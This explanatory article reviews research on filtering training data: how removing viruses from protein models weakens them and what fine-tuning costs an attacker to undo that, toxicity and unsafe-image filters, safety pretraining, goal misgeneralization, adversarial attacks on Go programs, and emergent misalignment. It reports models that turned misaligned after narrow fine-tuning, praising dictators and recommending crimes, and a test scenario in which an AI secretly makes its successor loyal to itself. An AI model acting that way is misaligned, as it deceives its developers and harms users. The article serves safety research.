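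### Larger models lose more

The table shows how removing all viruses changed performance on viral proteins.

| Parameters | Rise in prediction loss | Change in correlation for mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 means the filtered model typically gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability. On the mutation test, the changes in the three smallest models could easily be due to chance.

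The filtered models still improved at ranking viral mutations as they grew, but less than the unfiltered models did. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.071 with the filter and 0.196 without it, so the filtered models got 36% of the normal gain. For non-viral proteins, they got 99%. The 36% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 31 sets of viral measurements, and the true value could plausibly be from 13% to 60%.

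Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 at any size. This is an average over 3,000 proteins, so it could hide a larger increase in loss on the few that most resemble viral ones.

At 3 billion parameters, removing all viruses from the training data lowered the precision of contact predictions by 2.8 percentage points for viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points for non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the gain for non-viral proteins was 0.7 points. Leaving out viruses may have freed capacity for other proteins, but the evidence is weak because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and at 650 million parameters the effect on non-viral proteins ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 0.7, depending on the filter.

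Wider filters raised the loss on viral proteins more, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss by only 1.6 times as much. When a filter removed only some virus families, predictions for the remaining families hardly changed. ESM-2 apparently learns each family mostly from that family's own sequences and can't predict a missing family from the others. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict data on a few dangerous viruses and leave the rest available.

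### The family behind the average

Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss in the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viruses, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, compared with 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The drop for retroviruses accounts for about half of the average decline.

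The choice of test proteins magnifies this. Retroviruses account for about 3% of the viral sequences the filter removed but 18% of the viral test proteins, because the researchers sampled each tier separately. Weighting each tier by its real share of viral sequences would lower the rise in loss at 650 million parameters from the reported 0.125 to at most about 0.07.

Maiwald and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well the unfiltered models predict each viral family. Those models predict retroviruses best, so filtering can worsen their predictions most for that family. In the two largest models, filtering tended to do the most harm to predictions for the families that the unfiltered version predicted best. The filter had less effect on viruses that may be more dangerous. At 650 million parameters, the loss rose by 0.070 for pathogens on government control lists and by 0.008 for influenza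 A, which the researchers counted separately. ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins, and filtering might have a larger effect on a model that would otherwise learn more about these viruses.

### What it costs to undo the filter

To undo the filtering, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the viral proteins they had removed. The most expensive case was restoring the largest model's ability to predict hidden amino acids, which took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, or $47 to $79. Restoring its mutation predictions took about $16 to $23 worth of computing at the same prices.

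Those higher figures are for bacteriophages and unclassified viruses, which were the slowest to recover. Recovering them in the model with 650 million parameters cost about $14 to $15. Most proteins from human-infecting viruses cost $2 or less to recover, and those from listed pathogens cost about $4 to $6.

The recovered model still matched the unfiltered one after the researchers trained both further on laboratory measurements, with the two ending within 0.001 of each other on viral mutations. Fine-tuning on viruses alone did raise the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 at 650 million parameters. This increase was larger than the change the filter had caused, but far smaller than the viral losses that fine-tuning repaired, so it would hardly deter an attacker.

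Maiwald and colleagues also restored part of the missing ability with harmless data, by fine-tuning the filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one collection of viral mutation measurements and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with this fine-tuning and stayed ahead, but a laboratory adapting a filtered model for ordinary work could still partly undo the filter's effect without meaning to.

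These costs exclude finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this reasonable for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already public, but warn that it may not be reasonable for other models and kinds of data. Attackers also need some skill, though less than they used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that general AI agents can help people remove such safeguards, and that filtering slows or deters attackers without blocking them. A protein model's inability to act on its own is therefore little protection if another system can retrain it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

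### Whether size makes recovery harder

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered language models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. Much of the disagreement may come from how much pretraining each team gave its models. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, while Maiwald and colleagues used about 315 billion tokens at every size.

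The token counts below come from the compute that Maiwald and colleagues report for their slowest group of viruses. The last column is calculated as if pretraining data had grown in proportion to parameters, starting from the 150-million-parameter model.

| Parameters | Tokens needed to recover | Share of actual pretraining | Share if pretraining had grown with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 260–390 million | 0.08–0.12% | 0.08–0.12% |
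| 650 million | 920–1,050 million | 0.29–0.33% | 0.07–0.08% |
| 3 billion | 790–1,310 million | 0.25–0.42% | 0.01–0.02% |

With the same token counts, the share rises if the budget is fixed and falls if the budget grows. But the last column assumes that longer pretraining would not change how much fine-tuning is needed, and it probably would. At 650 million parameters, the extra loss on viral proteins from the widest filter grew from 0.058 to 0.147 during pretraining. Larger models with bigger budgets would presumably have more to recover, so the share might fall more slowly than in the table, or not at all. The two teams also studied very different data. Only a series of protein models trained with growing budgets could show whether the share falls.

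The table also shows that the two largest models may have needed about the same number of tokens. Restoring the larger one took more computing mainly because it uses about four times as much per token.

The total cost matters more to an attacker than either share. It rose roughly in proportion to model size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If that continued, restoring a protein model as large as the biggest Evo 2 would cost roughly $600 to $1,100. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but specialised biological models are still far smaller than the leading general ones.

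## Models trained without toxic text or unsafe images

Besides removing knowledge of subjects such as virology and medicine, developers filter out examples of bad conduct, such as insults, threats and violent pictures, so that a model won't imitate them. Removing these examples reduces bad output, but it can leave a language model worse at recognising abuse and easier to talk into harmful answers. Small language models have mostly behaved better when developers kept harmful material and explained it, labelled it or added good examples.

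### Knowledge and conduct

A model can't explain how a virus evades antibodies if it never learned how. But insults use ordinary words and require no special knowledge, so a model that writes fluently can produce one after training on very few. Removing examples of bad conduct therefore mostly changes how likely a model is to behave badly, not whether it can.

The two cases also differ in what developers want a model to know. The developer of a chemistry assistant may not mind if it knows no virology, but almost any model that talks to the public has to recognise abuse to avoid it. Unfamiliar words apparently helped Rathi and Radford's filtered models refuse medical questions, but a threat can consist entirely of familiar words.

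### What toxicity filters cost

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of data. For one set of models, they scored web pages with Jigsaw's Perspective tool, which estimates from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find a text profane, insulting or threatening. They discarded every page that scored above a threshold and trained on the rest.

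They then measured how often each model produced toxic text, partly by having it continue passages from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and, separately, to answer questions. The table shows the changes relative to a model trained on all the pages.

| Pages removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
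| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but reduced the model's recognition of toxic text by an average of 5.2% across four tests. On two of them, the score fell by one or two points out of 100. On the other two, which come from a collection of adversarial hate speech, it fell by about seven and nine points. So the filter reduced recognition most on examples that were already hard to classify, and fine-tuning on labelled examples did not restore it.

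Longpre and colleagues suggest that the filtered models may have done worse at question answering simply because they had less training data. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a quality filter that removed even more of the same collection slightly improved question answering. The kind of text the toxicity filter removed probably matters too. In another collection they studied, books contained unusually high levels of profanity and sexual content but also some of the best writing, so a filter aimed at strong language discards a lot of good prose.

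Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, doubts that a model needs to see harmful text to recognise it. Young argues that a model trained on textbooks and encyclopedias would notice overt abuse because it looks so unlike the training data. Young offers no experiments and concedes that the argument is weaker for subtle cases. The adversarial tests suggest that these are the cases where filtering hurts.

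### Why toxic data can make a model easier to control

If filtering weakens recognition, adding toxic text might strengthen it, and a developer could use the stronger recognition to suppress toxic output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

Their argument starts from how networks store concepts. A network seems to represent many concepts as directions in its internal activity, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. For a concept i with direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, they define:

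entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

A value of 0 means the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others. A value near 1 means the network can hardly change this concept without changing another. For example, if the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for sport, suppressing toxic text also damages text about sport.

Li and colleagues first trained a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of these patterns, their entanglement fell towards the average.

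They then trained language models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, while the amount of clean text stayed the same. Simple classifiers detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, from the internal activity of the 25% model than from that of the clean model. More parts of the network also became very good detectors, which was the more useful change.

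Steering relies on those parts, shifting the activity of the 30 best detectors away from the toxic direction as the model writes. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model on two tests, ToxiGen and the unfinished passages. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Steering | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Passages, clean | Passages, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
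|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan posts made the model more toxic without steering, as expected, but with steering it became less toxic than the clean model. Steering worked best when the posts made up ten percent of the training data. Above that share, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

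Comparing the models row by row makes the 4chan model look too good, though, because medium and strong steering damaged its general ability more. A fairer comparison is at equal loss. The 4chan model with medium steering has about the same loss as the clean model with strong steering, and it is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on the passages (14.3 against 13.3). The best evidence in favor of the 4chan data comes from weak steering, which helped on both tests with almost no damage to general ability.

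The benefit extends beyond steering. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the 10% model scored 27.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gave the 10% model a much smaller advantage, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model, a difference that could be due to chance.

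These models are very small, and the researchers say developers should find the right share of toxic data for themselves. The approach also assumes the developer controls how people use the model, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can turn the steering off. They would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had trained it on clean data.

### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also keep the information in a harmful page without keeping its tone. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and treated them according to their scores:

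- Pages that scored 0 stayed as they were.
- For pages that scored 1 to 3, a language model rewrote the content with context. One page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. It became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and why they happened.
- Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into educational articles on the ethics involved.
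- In a further version, they inserted a special warning tag at random points in harmful text. When the model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations and drops the half that the model thinks most likely to lead to the tag.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all the same instruction tuning, which included training to refuse harmful requests. After this tuning, the models looked about equally safe. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

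| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags and the search procedure | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. The tags and the search procedure together gave the largest improvement, 11.6 percentage points, followed by rewriting with 10.2 and refusals with 8.5. Moral education gave the smallest, 5.1 points, although Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest. The size of each gain also depends on the order of the steps, since later steps have less harm left to prevent. The tags had to be present from pretraining, because adding them only during instruction tuning left the success rate at about 30%.

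The researchers argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The results fit this explanation, but a language model that already had safety training wrote the new text, so the smaller model may have picked up that model's way of responding as well as learning about harm. Training on the same amount of synthetic text about harmless subjects would help separate these effects.

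A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding about filtering. It compared a model trained only on safe text with three models that started using the modified data at the beginning of training, after 20% of it, or after 60%. Before instruction tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. Under ordinary text generation, the models that started using the modified data after 20% or 60% were the safest. With the search procedure, the model that used it from the beginning was the safest, perhaps because a model needs long training to connect the tag with harm.

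The model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model given the modified data from the start. This may mean filtering discards facts that rewriting preserves, although the differences on the other capability tests were much smaller.

### Adding good examples

Removing bad examples sometimes helps. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models imitate what they read about AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between two actions in scenarios where the worse action was tempting. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

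A model trained on ordinary text chose the worse action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI, about 9% of the data, reduced this rate to 31%. Leaving that text in and adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well reduced it to 9%, though the documents made up only about 1% of the data. Combining the filtering with the added documents worked about as well as adding the documents alone.

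The invented documents gave that model an advantage because they described situations like those in the test. But on questions with no matching documents, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%, compared with 22% for filtering. After further training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the worse action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. A third model, trained on extra stories about AI behaving badly, also did better than the ordinary one after the same further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues described.

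Filtering probably helped here but not in Maini and colleagues' experiment because the tests measure different things. The scenarios spell out both actions, so the model only has to prefer the better one, whereas a model given a harmful request first has to recognise that it is harmful.

### Image models and the residual rate

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) reports the best controlled experiment on images. The researchers trained versions of the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on about 8 million captioned pictures. An automatic classifier flagged 1.2% of the pictures as unsafe, mostly for weapons, nudity, violence or sexual content. The researchers removed these pictures from one model's training data and duplicated them in the data for others. They had each model generate 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

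| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

For harmless prompts, every model's rate was about 1%, so the training data matters mainly when someone is trying to get an unsafe picture. In five repeat trainings, the 0% model averaged between 14.5% and 19.3%, and the 1.2% model between 21.6% and 22.0%, so filtering does reduce unsafe output. The effect is modest, though. Removing every flagged picture from the original collection cut unsafe output by about a fifth.

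The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images produced a rate of 20.6% when mixed into 8 million images and 26.2% when mixed into 1 million.

Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. A standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better, was 28.1 for the 0% model and 27.9 for the 1.2% model. This is unsurprising because so few pictures were removed. The test also used everyday captions, which would not reveal a loss in related subjects such as medical illustration. *Pristine Models* (2026) argues instead that a model trained only on safe images loses useful visual information. Its restricted concepts include celebrities and weapons, and a photograph of a celebrity presumably also teaches a model about faces and clothes. Its proposed method trains on all the images and tries to separate what the model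 learned from the unsafe ones into a part to keep and a part to remove, much as gradient routing does for text.

The benefit of filtering also shrank when Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four classifiers all rated safe. The 0% model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and the 9.6% model's from 26.4% to 32.2%. A developer who measures safety only after pretraining would miss these increases. The researchers think fine-tuning made the models better at drawing in general, including drawing what unsafe prompts describe.

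### How a model draws what it never saw

Friedrich and colleagues tested whether the 16.6% came from unsafe pictures that the classifier had missed. A majority vote of three other classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the pictures that had passed the filter. Training on pictures that all four classifiers rated safe still gave a rate of 13.6%, and the drop could be chance, given how much the 0% model varied between trainings. Real photographs, filtered in the same way as the original pictures, gave 23.1%.

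Unsafe output depends partly on the text encoder, a separately trained network that converts the prompt into numbers for the image generator. Removing pictures from the generator's training data does not change this encoder, so it may still represent the meaning of a violent prompt even if the generator was never trained on violent pictures. Replacing it with an encoder trained to lose such meanings lowered the rate of unsafe output to 9.6%.

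The researchers attribute much of the rest to composition. A generator that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid from harmless pictures can combine them into an image of a stabbing. The results by category fit this explanation. The 0% model produced violent images for 5.0% of the prompts, and the most contaminated model did so for 7.1%. The rate for nudity nearly doubled, from 2.7% to 5.1%, presumably because drawing it depends more on having seen examples. Knowledge of virology depends on the training data in a similar way, whereas a model can put together an insult from ordinary words, much as it can compose a violent image from harmless elements.

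Some of the residual rate may also be classifier error. A quarter of the way through training, the classifier flagged about a third of the 0% model's images, twice as many as at the end. The model can hardly have learned more about violence by then than by the end, so the classifier was probably misclassifying some badly drawn bodies as injuries or nudity. Even at the end of training, the four classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of this model's images.

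Text filters that check documents one at a time can't catch information that is dangerous only in combination, either. Young gives the example of a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial, which are each harmless but could together help someone make something dangerous.

### When to explain harmful material and when to remove it

Keeping harmful material in context is better than filtering it out when a model could produce the harm by combining ordinary material and has to recognise it in use, as with harassment, threats and deceit. Filtering can't remove the ability, and it may weaken the recognition that refusals depend on. Rewritten text also seems safer than raw abuse, because it doesn't need steering to undo its effects. However, the evidence comes from small language models, and a larger model might learn enough about abuse from the little that a filter misses.

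Removal is better when the harm depends on specific information or on knowing what something looks like. Rewriting is designed to preserve facts, so a protocol for growing a dangerous virus would still contain the instructions after someone added a paragraph on ethics. Images of child sexual abuse are unacceptable as training data whatever context is added, and Friedrich and colleagues note that they could not legally have trained on such material. Removal is also better for open-weight models when the alternative relies on steering or a special search procedure, since users can switch those off.

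A developer worried about biological weapons could combine the two approaches by filtering out technical papers and adding rewritten histories of past attacks and examples of refusals. The added text would teach the model what requests for help with such weapons look like and why to decline them. It might also help the model detect when an innocent-sounding question leads towards the removed subject.

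## How narrowly trained systems behave when conditions change

A narrowly trained system can do well on the inputs its developers expected but fail on others with no outward sign. Image classifiers, game-playing agents and a superhuman Go program have all failed this way. Fine-tuning a general model on narrow data can also change its behaviour far outside the subject of that data. The claim that narrow systems are predictable therefore depends heavily on what keeps their inputs similar to their training data.

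### Certainty far from the training data

Outside its domain, the transmission-shaft model Mini-Enedina produces gibberish, which readers can recognize as a failure. Classifier errors often have no such visible sign. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU networks, a common type, assign almost total confidence to their answers on inputs far from their training data.

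The proof covers networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a bend. A network combines a finite number of ReLUs, so the graph of a network with a single input consists of straight pieces and continues in a straight line beyond the last bend.

Take an invented network with two ReLUs that tells grapefruit from lemons by their diameter, x, in centimetres. Its training fruit measured between 5 and 14 cm. The network computes a score, s, and converts it into a probability that the object is a grapefruit:

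s = max(0, x) − 0.5 × max(0, x − 12) − 9

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

| Object | Diameter | Score | Probability of grapefruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest lemon in training | 5 cm | −4 | 1.8% |
| Borderline fruit | 9 cm | 0 | 50% |
| Largest grapefruit in training | 14 cm | 4 | 98.2% |
| Football | 22 cm | 8 | 99.97% |
| Beach ball | 40 cm | 17 | 99.999996% |

Beyond the last bend, at 12 cm, the score rises by half a point per centimetre without levelling off, so the network gives a football a higher score than any fruit in its training data.

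Hein and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with any number of inputs. If we multiply almost any input by a large enough number, the network's confidence in some class comes as close to 100% as we like. The network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear in each, so a path straight outwards eventually stays in one region. There, the score of one class rises faster than the others. The only exception is a region where two classes have exactly the same slope, which hardly ever happens in a normally trained network.

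To test this, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until trained networks gave 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so most of the scaled inputs were not valid images, and the researchers accept that the theorem does not directly apply to images. But when they forced the values back into the valid range, every network still gave over 95% confidence on more than 98% of the results.

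Broad models have this problem too, because no training set covers every input, but a specialist is more likely to meet inputs outside its training data. The network's design causes the problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which compare each input with stored training examples, give every class about the same probability far from the data. Text has no equivalent of multiplying an input by 28, so the theorem has little direct bearing on language models. However, filtered models that gave fluent but false medical answers failed in a similar way.

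### A coin that never moved

A system can also stay competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They generated 100,000 levels with different layouts, so memorising a route would not have worked.

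Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

The training levels varied a great deal, but in every one, an agent that sought the coin and an agent that simply ran right would have earned the same reward. Running right was apparently easier to learn, and nothing in the training data could have prevented the failure.

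A simple score can hide the mistake, because an agent that runs right often bumps into the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent didn't seek out the coin, but still got it in 59% of the levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent.

Inspecting the network might not have revealed the goal either, because the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different wrong goals. The reward estimate was highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

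Fairly little variation was enough to reduce the error. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in only the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. Other tasks need more variation. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around that corner, the agents still relied partly on location, and stopped only once the region was quite large.

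The proportions of things in the training data matter as well as which things it includes. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A developer who narrows data can create this problem just by changing the proportions.

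Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when a wrong goal can survive training. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels in which the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, and let ε be how far below the best possible average reward training may stop. The wrong goal can survive if:

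α ≤ ε

An agent that fails completely in 1% of levels and is perfect in the rest still averages 0.99. If training stops within 0.02 of the best average, it may produce this agent. The theorem proves only that this can happen, so it is consistent with the large improvement from varying 2% of the levels.

One remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the highest regret, which is the gap between the reward it gets and the best possible reward. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in the levels that expose that goal, so those levels become common in training. In experiments, this reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it. It also works only if the developer can generate those levels, so it can't help if narrowing has ruled them out altogether.

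Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. How much harm a narrow system can do with the wrong goal depends on its skills. An agent that can only run and jump in a video game can't do much, but one that controls machinery could.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

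Go seems like an ideal domain for a narrowly trained system. Its rules are complete and never change, and a program can generate as many practice games as its developer can pay to compute. Aguirre chose the Go program AlphaGo as his example of a capable but very controllable system. KataGo, an open-source program of the same general type, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human.

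In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering it into a type of position that KataGo badly misjudges. The same attack sometimes beat other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

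These positions are legal Go, so they are within the target domain. An amateur can easily learn to handle them. KataGo presumably met very few in training, since neither side in its practice games was trying to reach them.

KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, which used 8% as much computing as the defence, the attacker won 92% of games. After nine rounds of retraining KataGo and the attacker in turn, the last attacker still won 42% of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

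The third defence replaced the type of neural network. The new program played at a top human level, but it too lost most of its games to an attacker trained against it. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness. An opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may never reveal a mistake that both sides make. If they are right, the training distribution was too narrow within its own domain, and a developer would need a wider range of opponents to fix the problem.

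Retraining made attacks take more effort and reliably stopped any attack that stayed the same. That may be enough for a specialist system that nobody is trying to defeat, such as a program that predicts protein structures, but it is not enough for one that faces opponents, such as a fraud detector. An opponent can search for the rare inputs that cause errors, even when the average error rate is low.

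KataGo's failures are not evidence that narrow training makes systems less robust than broad training would. General models also fail when people search for their weaknesses, and nobody has compared KataGo with a broadly trained program of equal strength.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

The systems above were trained narrowly from the start. Specialist systems are more commonly general models fine-tuned on one task, and narrow data carries a further risk for them.

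In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's general model GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, sometimes praising dictators or recommending crimes. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives their rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In this method, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and is reasonably coherent, which excludes gibberish.

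The 6% figure better indicates how common the behaviour was. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting.

Two controls narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code in general was not the cause. The effect also largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

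OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect, while training on correct advice about the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to catch when checking training data by eye. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

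The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several features that had become more active, including one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open-weight models to web documents of the kind used in pretraining, especially stories about villains and domination.

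If this explanation is right, emergent misalignment is a risk of fine-tuning a broad model on narrow data, and is not evidence about models that were narrow from the start. A model trained only on Python would not have learned about villains it could imitate, or any general conduct that fine-tuning could corrupt. But other explanations are possible. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), one group argues that a broad change in behaviour is easier for a model to learn than a change confined to one subject.

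Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested how far a model's habit of giving bad answers spreads beyond the kind it was trained on. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and fine-tuned models on bad answers from one combination at a time. The habit spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A developer therefore can't assume that bad medical advice in the training data will affect only medical answers.

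They saw similar spread in a small model pretrained from scratch on invented strings of symbols, where one of two possible answers was defined as misaligned. A narrow lesson can therefore spread without stories about villains in the training data. But this model, too, had trained on every combination of subject and task before it was fine-tuned on just one of them.

### How reliable the effect is

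Later replications differ in how easily the effect appears. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models trained on insecure code showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. Training on bad advice seems to produce the effect in smaller models, since Askin and colleagues found it in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

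Nadaf could not reproduce the original control's result in the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5–8.0% of the time when the same code was framed as educational. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends strongly on seemingly minor properties of the training data and may partly be an artefact of them.

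The best evidence that the effect is real comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on about 3,200 questions, excluding any on the subject of the fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same requests with good answers, and the controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. Models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways, so the rate alone describes the problem poorly.

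The effect may also be avoidable. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the narrow task before their wider behaviour changed, so stopping training at the last safe point preserved 93% of task performance on average. The OpenAI team found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, good data on almost any combination of subject and task did the same.

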